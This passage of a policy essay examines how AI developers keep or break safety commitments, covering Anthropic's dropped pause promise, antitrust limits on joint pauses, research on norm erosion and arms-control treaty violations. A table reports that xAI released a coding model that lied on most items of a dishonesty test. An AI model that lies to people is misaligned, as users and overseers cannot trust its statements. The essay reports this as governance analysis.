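Williams and Freund share part of this concern. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and deploying without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal. A published report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment won't have the same effect. Some people also trust Anthropic less because it had let them believe the pause promise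 was firmer than it was.

They became more positive as they studied the policy. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also value the new reports on overall risk, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys especially capable models.

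Honesty is a good reason to prefer an open revision to a promise that Anthropic expects to break, but it doesn't settle whether the company chose the right new promise. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and lower them if rivals didn't follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome can depend entirely on the first move. Two players who copy each other's last move each get 3 points a round if both start by keeping the commitment, but only 1 point a round if both start by breaching it, because neither ever sees the other keep it. Anthropic's policy is better than starting with a breach, since it keeps a minimum level of protection whatever happens. But if every developer adopted only the conditional promises, none would have to make the first improvement.

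### Going first in the hope that others will follow

One way out is for somebody to go first. Suppose both developers have been breaching for 1 point a round, and A keeps the commitment for two rounds to see whether B follows. If B copies A's previous move, A gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every round after that. With a discount factor of 0.8, the attempt gains A

−1 + (0.8 × 2)/(1 − 0.8) = 7 points.

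If B never follows, A loses 1 point in each of the two rounds and then gives up, for a discounted loss of 1.8. So the attempt is worth making if the chance that B will follow is above 1.8/8.8, or about 20 per cent. This threshold is low, but it would be higher if B could use those two rounds to win the race.

Anthropic announced several steps of this kind on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused some model launches and brought in embedded evaluators. As an experiment,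 it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

None of this depended on what rivals did, and no clause in Appendix A appears to have required it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

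The gain in safety may be smaller than that suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to do more. If Anthropic maintains the wait as AI takes over more of its own development, the policy could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, under an international agreement if possible, but he considers the wait useful practice. His estimates concern when dangerous AI arrives, while Amodei's comparison concerns Anthropic's place in the race. Both could be right, since the delay might considerably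 weaken Anthropic's position while postponing dangerous AI very little.

A company's safety practice could achieve more if competitors copied it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's published safety techniques and copy responsible practices to attract staff, customers and good publicity. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

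With the standard payoffs, a developer whose rival is already keeping the commitment gains 2 points in the current round by breaching it. The recruits and customers it would attract by keeping the commitment would have to be worth more than 2 points to be reason enough on their own. Publishing a safety report probably meets that test, because it is fairly cheap and the public can see it. Delaying a large training run is less likely to, because it is expensive and a job candidate may never hear about it.

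Some evidence suggests that companies copy some of their rivals' safety practices. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and say these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic's began work, though on narrower terms. But the companies had other reasons too, since the Seoul commitments required signatories to publish frameworks and the White House Accord called for outside evaluators. Amodei's account of recruitment also comes from a chief executive defending his own strategy, and he doesn't say how often a rival's new interest led to lasting change.

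Examples of companies copying a costly delay are harder to find. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead observes that tens of thousands of people signed its open letter and no company paused. The letter was a request rather than an example set by a competitor, so its failure is only partial evidence against Amodei's idea. The six-week delay will be a better test, although rivals may not have time to notice it, change their plans and announce a response. The 14-day wait gives rivals more opportunities to respond because it recurs with each new frontier model.

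Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race if even the best company's safety is inadequate, especially as Amodei says a company can still set an example from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment method, but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and so give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

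### What antitrust law allows rivals to do together

A joint pause would mean that no lab had to pause first, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. These usually include agreements among competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

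Felstead applied the law to four ways of arranging a pause after a model fails a safety test, based on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. The table adds two arrangements that matter for retaliation.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Low | It has made no agreement |
| Each company independently publishes a policy of responding to its rivals | Low, if the policies really are independent | Courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement |
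| Each company hires the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one company's model fails | Uncertain | The contracts are separate, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies contract with each other to pause | High | A court may call it an agreement to limit output |
| The companies jointly refuse to deal with a violator | High if they control something it needs | A court may call it a group boycott |
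| The companies pause because a law requires it | None | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

A joint pause needs clear commitments, verification and consequences for cheating to be credible, but these also make it easier to prosecute. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement exists.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought their products. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the prospect of years of litigation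 and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

That litigation began on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of the case rests on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies said the same day that they agreed with it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. If public statements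 of support are enough to prove an agreement, competitor clauses become riskier too, because a company could use one to invite its rivals to slow down with it.

Companies that punish a violator together face a similar problem. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The court rejected the designers' defence that they were only fighting piracy. In 1985 it was more lenient towards a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, holding that an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group controls something its competitors need.

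By that reasoning, five signatories of the White House Accord could more safely drop the sixth from a discussion group than cut it off from chips or vital security information. The penalties that would hurt a violator most are therefore the most dangerous for rivals to impose together. A company acting alone can usually refuse to do business with another, but the law gives less freedom to one with monopoly power, which would be a concern for Nvidia.

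This is awkward for the accord, because Trump expects the companies to police each other. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiments, groups did better when they voted on punishments than when individuals punished alone. But antitrust law pushes each company to decide on and impose penalties by itself, with the risk of error and self-interest that this involves.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust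 Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the current leaders' profits whether or not it made anyone safer.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies has more support than a special exemption written by Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and almost none wanted an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but agency guidance would help. The lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One expert in the survey warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

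Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The accord's signatories could submit a procedure for judging breaches and agreeing on penalties before they need to use it. A favourable letter would reassure them about the risk of a federal challenge, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

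## How unpunished and copied breaches weaken a norm

Antitrust law gives a company good reason to respond to a rival's breach alone, or not at all. Either way, other developers will see whether anyone still takes the promise seriously, and that may affect whether they continue to keep it themselves.

### Why one breach need not weaken a norm

A norm is a rule that people follow partly because of what they expect from each other. *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation* (Keuschnigg and Wolbring, 2015) draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which are about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are about what others think people ought to do. A developer is following a norm if it tests its models partly because it expects rivals to test theirs and to object if it skips its own tests. If it expected rivals to test but not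 to object, its own testing would only be a habit.

After a single breach, parties expect slightly less compliance from others, but they may still expect others to object to violations. A company that denies a breach implies that the accusation would be serious if it were true. One that offers an excuse claims an exception to a rule it otherwise accepts, and one that apologizes admits that the rule applied. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) point out that a breach can even strengthen a norm if the offender defends it as a valid exception or if others condemn it. They consider a norm stable as long as most parties keep it and still describe a violation as a violation. A norm erodes when violations become common and people stop calling them violations.

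### Why political scientists disagree about dying norms

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in a 2012 article that a norm starts to decline when violations go unpunished. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary, it disappears once people no longer treat the new practice as a violation. The cases include the norms against using mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. In later work, Panke and Petersohn looked at norms whose challengers are stronger than their defenders. Such a norm is likely to disappear if it is precise and circumstances are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, but it survives if it is vague and circumstances are stable. This is awkward for AI, where circumstances change quickly and outsiders can check only the precise promises.

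McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, puts more weight on how powerful people justify a violation. The United States used torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and McKeown argues that members of the Bush administration made it widely acceptable within the country by presenting it as a necessary tool in the War on Terror. Most of the world still thought torture was wrong, but McKeown warned that further torture by liberal states might cause an international crisis for the norm. On this account, the violation would have done the norm less harm if officials had kept it secret and denied it.

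Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think an argument's effect on a norm depends mostly on what the argument is about. Arguments about whether the norm covers a particular case (its application) often make it clearer, while arguments about whether the norm should exist (its validity) tend to weaken it over time.

Their example of an argument about application concerns the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members adopted in 2005. Under this principle, every state must protect its people from atrocities such as genocide, and other states should step in if it massively fails to do so. In 2008 Bernard Kouchner, France's foreign minister, wanted to apply the principle to Myanmar, whose military rulers had refused foreign help after a tropical storm. Other governments disagreed. The dispute established that the principle doesn't normally cover natural disasters, and it left the principle intact.

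The ban on commercial whaling took hold and later weakened. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. Campaigners had persuaded some governments, and the United States had threatened others with sanctions. Debate later shifted from how to apply the ban to whether to have one, and observers began to say it was close to collapse. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

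In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found support for this distinction in a larger set of cases, but only when arguments about application didn't become permanent. In the recent cases, whether challengers turned against the rule itself depended on how fair they thought international institutions' procedures were. In the historical cases, it depended instead on the challengers' relative power.

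Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, dispute that the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture died, along with the norm that states should formally declare war. They found instead that norms had become obsolete, or that states had modified or replaced them. In their view, other researchers go wrong by studying one norm at a time and by measuring its strength by compliance. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules, which help them survive even frequent violations. They add that a norm that seems to be declining sometimes reappears later, perhaps in a modified form.

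Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that assessments of a norm's robustness depend on the concepts behind them and have often conflicted. McKeown could be right about torture, and so could Percy and Sandholtz, if the norm lost much of its force in one country for several years but didn't disappear. For AI, such a lapse matters more than the eventual recovery. If a norm of testing dangerous models lapsed for five years and then revived, it would count as resilient, but the revival might come too late to prevent a disaster.

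### How one company's threshold can decide the outcome

None of these accounts predicts how far a particular breach will spread. A model the sociologist Mark Granovetter made famous in 1978 shows why this is hard to predict. Each party stops complying once it sees a certain number of others in breach, called its threshold. In this example, six companies have made the same promise. Each letter stands for a company, and the column under it gives that company's threshold.

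| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Companies in breach at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Second group** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the first group of six companies, A breaches the promise whatever the others do. B breaches after seeing one violator, C after seeing two, and so on until nobody complies. The second group is identical except that B breaches only after seeing two violators. A still breaches, but no other company follows, because each needs to see at least two violators. An observer who saw only the results might conclude that the first group had never cared about the promise, although five of its six members would have kept it if A had.

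B's threshold might be higher for ordinary reasons, such as a cautious new safety director or the prospect of a fine. A penalty that doesn't change A's behaviour can therefore still be worthwhile if it deters B.

Retaliation in kind can have the opposite effect. Suppose F, the most committed company in the second group, drops its own safeguard for a month to punish A. The others now see two companies in breach. B and C stop complying, which brings the total to four, and then D and E stop too. If F then restores its safeguard, each of the other five still sees four others in breach, which is enough to keep all of them from returning. The collapse happens only if the others count F's act as a breach. If they see it as fair punishment, as contrite players would, they still count only one violator. So F has to convince B, C, D and E that its reprisal was justified, whether or not A agrees.

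A false report of a breach can do the same damage, because a company's choice depends on what it believes about the others. In the second group, a mistaken report that F had skipped its tests would be enough to end the norm.

Publicizing real breaches also carries a risk. Keuschnigg and Wolbring mention the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's argument that people's ignorance of how often others break a rule can stop violations from spreading. They also cite an experiment in which people became more likely to misbehave after learning that other participants had misbehaved. A public list of broken AI promises could therefore weaken the norm it is meant to protect if readers mainly learn from it that everyone breaks their promises, but without such a list nobody can condemn the offenders.

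The model gives every violator equal weight and keeps thresholds fixed. In practice, a breach by a leading developer probably influences others more than a breach by a small company.

### What people do when they see others break a rule

People copy violations even when they have nobody to retaliate against. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) gave 842 students 100 points each, worth $10, and credited the same amount to a charity each student chose. In each of 20 rounds, with fresh points each time, students could give points to their charity, take points from it or do neither. Their choices didn't affect each other's earnings, and they couldn't punish anyone. Other students the researchers surveyed recognized that taking was wrong, but more than 40 per cent of the participants took something in the first round.

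After that round, the researchers put the students in groups of two or four. Some never saw what the others in their group did, and some saw every choice. A third set saw every choice and also learned whether the others had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team.

| What students could see | Change in average transfer to the charity after round 1 | Response to each point that others took | Response to each point that others gave |
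|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.9 points | – | – |
| Others' choices | −21.9 points | 0.24 points less | no clear effect |
| Others' choices and baseball answers | −7.5 points | 0.12 points less | 0.20 points more |

The fall among students who saw nothing was not statistically significant. Those who saw only choices copied bad examples but not good ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2020), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues traced the decline to changed beliefs about the norm. The decline was mainly among people who had obeyed the norm at first.

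A trivial question about baseball halved students' response to bad examples and led them to respond to good ones. The researchers think the question made students feel they belonged to the same group, but acknowledge that they would need another control condition to be sure. If they are right, good examples may have some influence among American AI companies, whose staff often know each other and move between employers. Such influence is less likely between rival states.

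Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg ran six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen to test whether seeing one rule broken leads people to break a different one (*The spreading of disorder*, 2008). In one, described in the Wilson Quarterly (2009), notices told people not to lock bicycles to a fence and to walk about 220 yards to another entrance. When nobody had locked a bicycle to the fence, 73 per cent of people took the detour, compared with 18 per cent when somebody had. In another experiment, litter or graffiti roughly doubled the share of passers-by who stole an envelope with a visible five-euro note from a mailbox.

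Later studies repeated parts of this work. Keuschnigg and Wolbring ran three experiments in Munich, and Lanfear observed 2,786 passers-by in Seattle for *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (2017). The last two columns compare people who saw no sign of rule-breaking with people who did.

| Study | Sign of rule-breaking | What people did | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuschnigg and Wolbring | Rubbish in a bicycle park | Dropped a flyer on the ground | 34.7% | 53.9% |
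| Keuschnigg and Wolbring | Another pedestrian crossing on red | Crossed on red | 18.4% | 44.8% |
| Keuschnigg and Wolbring | Wrecked bicycles near a mailbox | Posted a lost letter | 19.3% | 11.9% |
| Lanfear | Litter and graffiti near a mailbox | Posted a lost letter | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Lanfear | Litter and graffiti near a mailbox | Stole the letter | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The Seattle study did not reproduce the increase in theft. It recorded only 47 thefts, so it could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a doubling. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, studied 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found that disorder had a smaller effect than originally thought. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) had already criticized the methods and statistics of the Groningen experiments.

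The evidence that people copy violations of the same rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that small violations lead to serious ones. A late safety report is more likely to encourage other late reports than to encourage the release of a dangerous model. Keuschnigg and Wolbring, who put up to 100 euros in their lost letters, also conclude that these effects are limited to situations where little is at stake. When a breach is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a company will probably weigh carefully what it stands to gain and lose, whatever example its rivals set.

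### What each response tells onlookers

A response to a breach can change how many violators onlookers see and whether they see anyone object.

| Response to A's breach | Companies visibly in breach | What onlookers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A | Nobody minded, or nobody noticed |
| Retaliation in kind | A and the retaliator | Two companies can manage without the safeguard, though one says it had a reason |
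| Separate penalty with a stated reason | A | At least one company still applies the rule and will go to some trouble to defend it |

Saying nothing takes little effort and may be the best response to a trivial breach that few people know about. But when a breach is common knowledge, onlookers are likely to take silence for indifference, even if rivals have complained in private.

Retaliation in kind is the hardest response for onlookers to distinguish from copying. Explaining the retaliation helps, but a company that calls a safeguard essential and then suspends it for a month will not convince everyone.

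A separate penalty also needs an explanation. If Nvidia stopped supplying a developer without saying why, other companies might suspect that it was favouring another customer. A clear objection may help even if the penalty is small. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* suggests that seeing a rule broken weakens people's general wish to behave appropriately, as well as their fear of punishment. Seeing somebody defend the rule gives onlookers a reason to keep taking it seriously.

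The whaling ban shows the uses and limits of separate penalties. The United States stayed out of whaling itself and threatened countries that undermined the ban with restrictions on their seafood imports and the loss of their fishing rights in American waters. The threats worked on Japan and the Soviet Union, among others. But by 1988 the United States had reduced foreign fishing allocations to zero anyway, so it could no longer threaten to withdraw them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a norm's validity comes mainly from shared acceptance and only secondarily from enforcement. A government that gave up whaling to protect its fishing fleet may not have decided that whaling was wrong.

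Penalties can also backfire if the target thinks the procedure is unfair. Judging by the recent cases that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, a company that thinks this may stop arguing that it kept the rule and start arguing against the rule itself. Hearing the company's explanation before penalizing it would reduce that risk.

### How AI companies explained themselves, and who objected

Several of the best-known disputes in AI concern safety reports. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report, and called the release experimental. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

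When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized the company. They were speaking for themselves, and neither of their employers announced a penalty. xAI published a report the following month, though not necessarily because of the criticism.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes further cases recorded by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of companies' safety policies. xAI missed its Seoul deadline of February 2025. It published only a draft that month, mostly placeholders, and produced a fuller framework six months later. Three other cases depended on what a company's own framework required.

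| Company | Promise | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, a week after publishing the promise | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | To apply safeguards against misalignment to models with "High" cybersecurity abilities | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that, it acknowledged, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods |
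| Google, February 2026 | To evaluate updates that bring meaningful new capabilities | Upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1, and published no new evaluation | Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied |

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit, so the company may still have cared about meeting it. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that OpenAI's wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question. Google later said that it had carried out additional evaluations of Deep Think. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggested to the Midas Project that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Gallagher reports the views of outside critics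 and doesn't discuss how competitors responded, so the account leaves open whether they ignored these cases or complained privately.

Nearly all the companies' explanations are arguments about how their commitments apply. No company said that safety reports or risk thresholds were a bad idea, which is a good sign by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction. But Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also warn that constant dispute can weaken a norm. Governments settled Kouchner's question about natural disasters, but nobody has ruled on whether a coding model may lie more often than other models, so the next company can use the same excuse.

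It is also hard to say whether the companies copied each other. Google's late report and OpenAI's missing one came within weeks of each other, but both companies were under the same pressure to release models quickly. Bicchieri and colleagues could separate the effect of seeing others' choices from the effect of temptation because some of their students saw none, whereas every leading AI developer has seen some of its rivals' choices. Not every promise has weakened, either. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

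Anthropic breached nothing when it openly dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but the decision may have weakened the norm more than any of these breaches. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was questioning whether a company should have to pause alone at all, and so whether the rule is valid. His explanation also showed rivals that Anthropic's restraint had a limit. Gallagher also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with California's law, which left its more detailed policy voluntary, and predicts that other companies will do the same.

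In the same month, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping a limit on the use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to take the same position, but xAI had reportedly already agreed to supply Grok for classified use without restrictions. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

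OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and no joint promise forbade these deals. Even so, other developers saw a company lose a customer for refusing to give up a limit, and a rival reach an agreement with that customer the same day. The public's reaction was more encouraging, with Claude rising to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the refusal.

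## What states did when arms-control treaties were broken

Governments have been catching each other breaking arms-control treaties for decades, so they have far more experience than AI companies of deciding how to respond to violations. In January 1961, while the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article titled "After Detection—What?" Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé pointed out that even near-certain detection won't deter a state that expects to discourage, avoid or withstand the other side's reaction.

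### Why getting caught may cost a cheat nothing

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might react politically, take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé had doubts about the first three. World opinion against a violator fades quickly. Political sanctions are hard to keep up because the injured country often doesn't want to endanger its other plans. And restoring the earlier situation may leave the violator no worse off than if it had never signed.

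Suppose a state gets nothing from the agreement itself but would gain g from an undetected violation, and the chance of detection is q. If the other side only restores the earlier situation, cheating is worth (1 − q)g on average, which is positive even if inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations. In Iklé's phrase, the cheat can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". An extra penalty F removes the incentive only if

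qF ≥ (1 − q)g.

F must be at least a quarter of the gain if inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, and at least equal to the gain if they catch half.

A developer that answers a breach by permanently dropping the same safeguard only restores the situation that existed before the agreement. That deters a rival that values the agreement, but not one that joined to cheat. Iklé thought that to deter the second kind of rival, the injured side must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

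Roberts adds two obstacles that Iklé didn't foresee. First, allies may not believe the evidence. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to prove it, and many friendly governments stopped trusting American evidence. Roberts suspects that some of them found it easier to argue about evidence than to join in penalties. Second, a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. A dangerous AI model could do harm far from the country that built it, which might give more governments a reason to care.

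### Is the rival greedy or frightened?

A government that decides to respond still has to guess why its rival broke the agreement. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways to guess wrong, and his *War and Misperception* (1988) links them to the two world wars. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight. It takes their compromises for weakness and demands more. In the spiral model, two states have differences they could settle, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each makes threats to protect itself, and the threats convince the other that it faces an aggressor.

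Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident China would not see them as a threat. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile.

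However, a series of reprisals doesn't prove that the two sides have misunderstood each other. Jervis argues that the steady decline in relations between the United States and Japan in the 1930s mostly revealed a real conflict. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it.

The two models imply opposite policies, so it matters which one applies. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, lists some signs that help identify which one does.

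| Question | Penalties are safer if | Concessions are safer if |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rival want? | It has larger aims than it admits, and knows it | It wants to keep what it has, or sincerely believes that it does |
| Are its claims legitimate? | No, and it knows that they aren't | Yes, or it sincerely thinks so |
| How strong is it? | Strong, so it will think its threats produced the concession | Weak, so it is less likely to think so |
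| Would the concession make it more powerful? | Yes, so it could take more later | No |

For AI, these signs can conflict. A government that sincerely reads a testing promise more loosely than its rival does is a poor target for punishment. But if it wants advanced chips as a concession, granting them would increase its power. Jervis recommends mixing firmness and reassurance in a way that won't fail disastrously if the guess is wrong, though he admits neither politicians nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

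### Why equal retaliation can escalate

Two parties may escalate even when both try to respond in exact proportion. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. Each was told to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent at each turn. At that rate, it nearly doubles in two turns and reaches 13 times its original strength after eight.

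In a second test, people also pressed too hard when they tried to reproduce a machine's push with their own finger, but they were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the machine. The researchers concluded that the brain discounts sensations that a person's own movement causes, so a push feels weaker to the person giving it than to the person receiving it.

The fingertip experiment can't show how large a similar bias would be in politics. If the bias were the same size, a ministry that tried to respond with two thirds of the harm it had suffered would inflict 92 per cent. After ten reprisals, the harm would still be 43 per cent of the original, instead of less than 2 per cent. The joystick result suggests a partial remedy, which is to base penalties on an outside measure, such as days of testing missed or dollars lost, rather than on how aggrieved the injured party feels.

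### Gestures that a cheat wouldn't make

After a feud, a rival's promise to cooperate is hard to believe, because a rival planning to cheat would promise the same thing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can rebuild trust through gestures that require a larger sacrifice than a state planning to cheat would accept.

With the payoffs used so far, suppose two developers have been breaching for 1 point a round, and one wants the other to trust it again. If it is patient (δ = 0.8), it will keep the renewed commitment and get 3 points instead of 1 every round, a total discounted gain of 10. If it is impatient (δ = 0.3), it will breach at once and get 5 points instead of 1 for a single round, a gain of 4. A gesture that requires giving up 6 points is therefore worth making only for a patient developer. Giving up 2 points would prove nothing, because an impatient developer would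 do it too, and having to give up 12 would deter even a patient one.

Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. A year later he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. He would have been unlikely to do either if the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack Western Europe. An AI developer could similarly reassure its rivals by delaying a valuable model or letting inspectors into its laboratories, provided they can see what it is giving up.

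### Three treaties and their violators

The cases below differ in the quality of the evidence and, even more, in what the violator stood to lose.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | INF Treaty | Syria's chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar too far inland | Russia tested and deployed a missile with a banned range | Syria kept and used chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them |
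| **Evidence** | A huge building that satellites could photograph | Secret American intelligence about flight tests | Samples, witnesses and international investigations |
| **Reply** | The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to sign new ones | The United States left the treaty | Air strikes, sanctions and eventually the loss of Syria's vote |
| **Outcome** | The Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar | The treaty ended | Syria lost most of its stockpile, but attacks continued |

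### Krasnoyarsk

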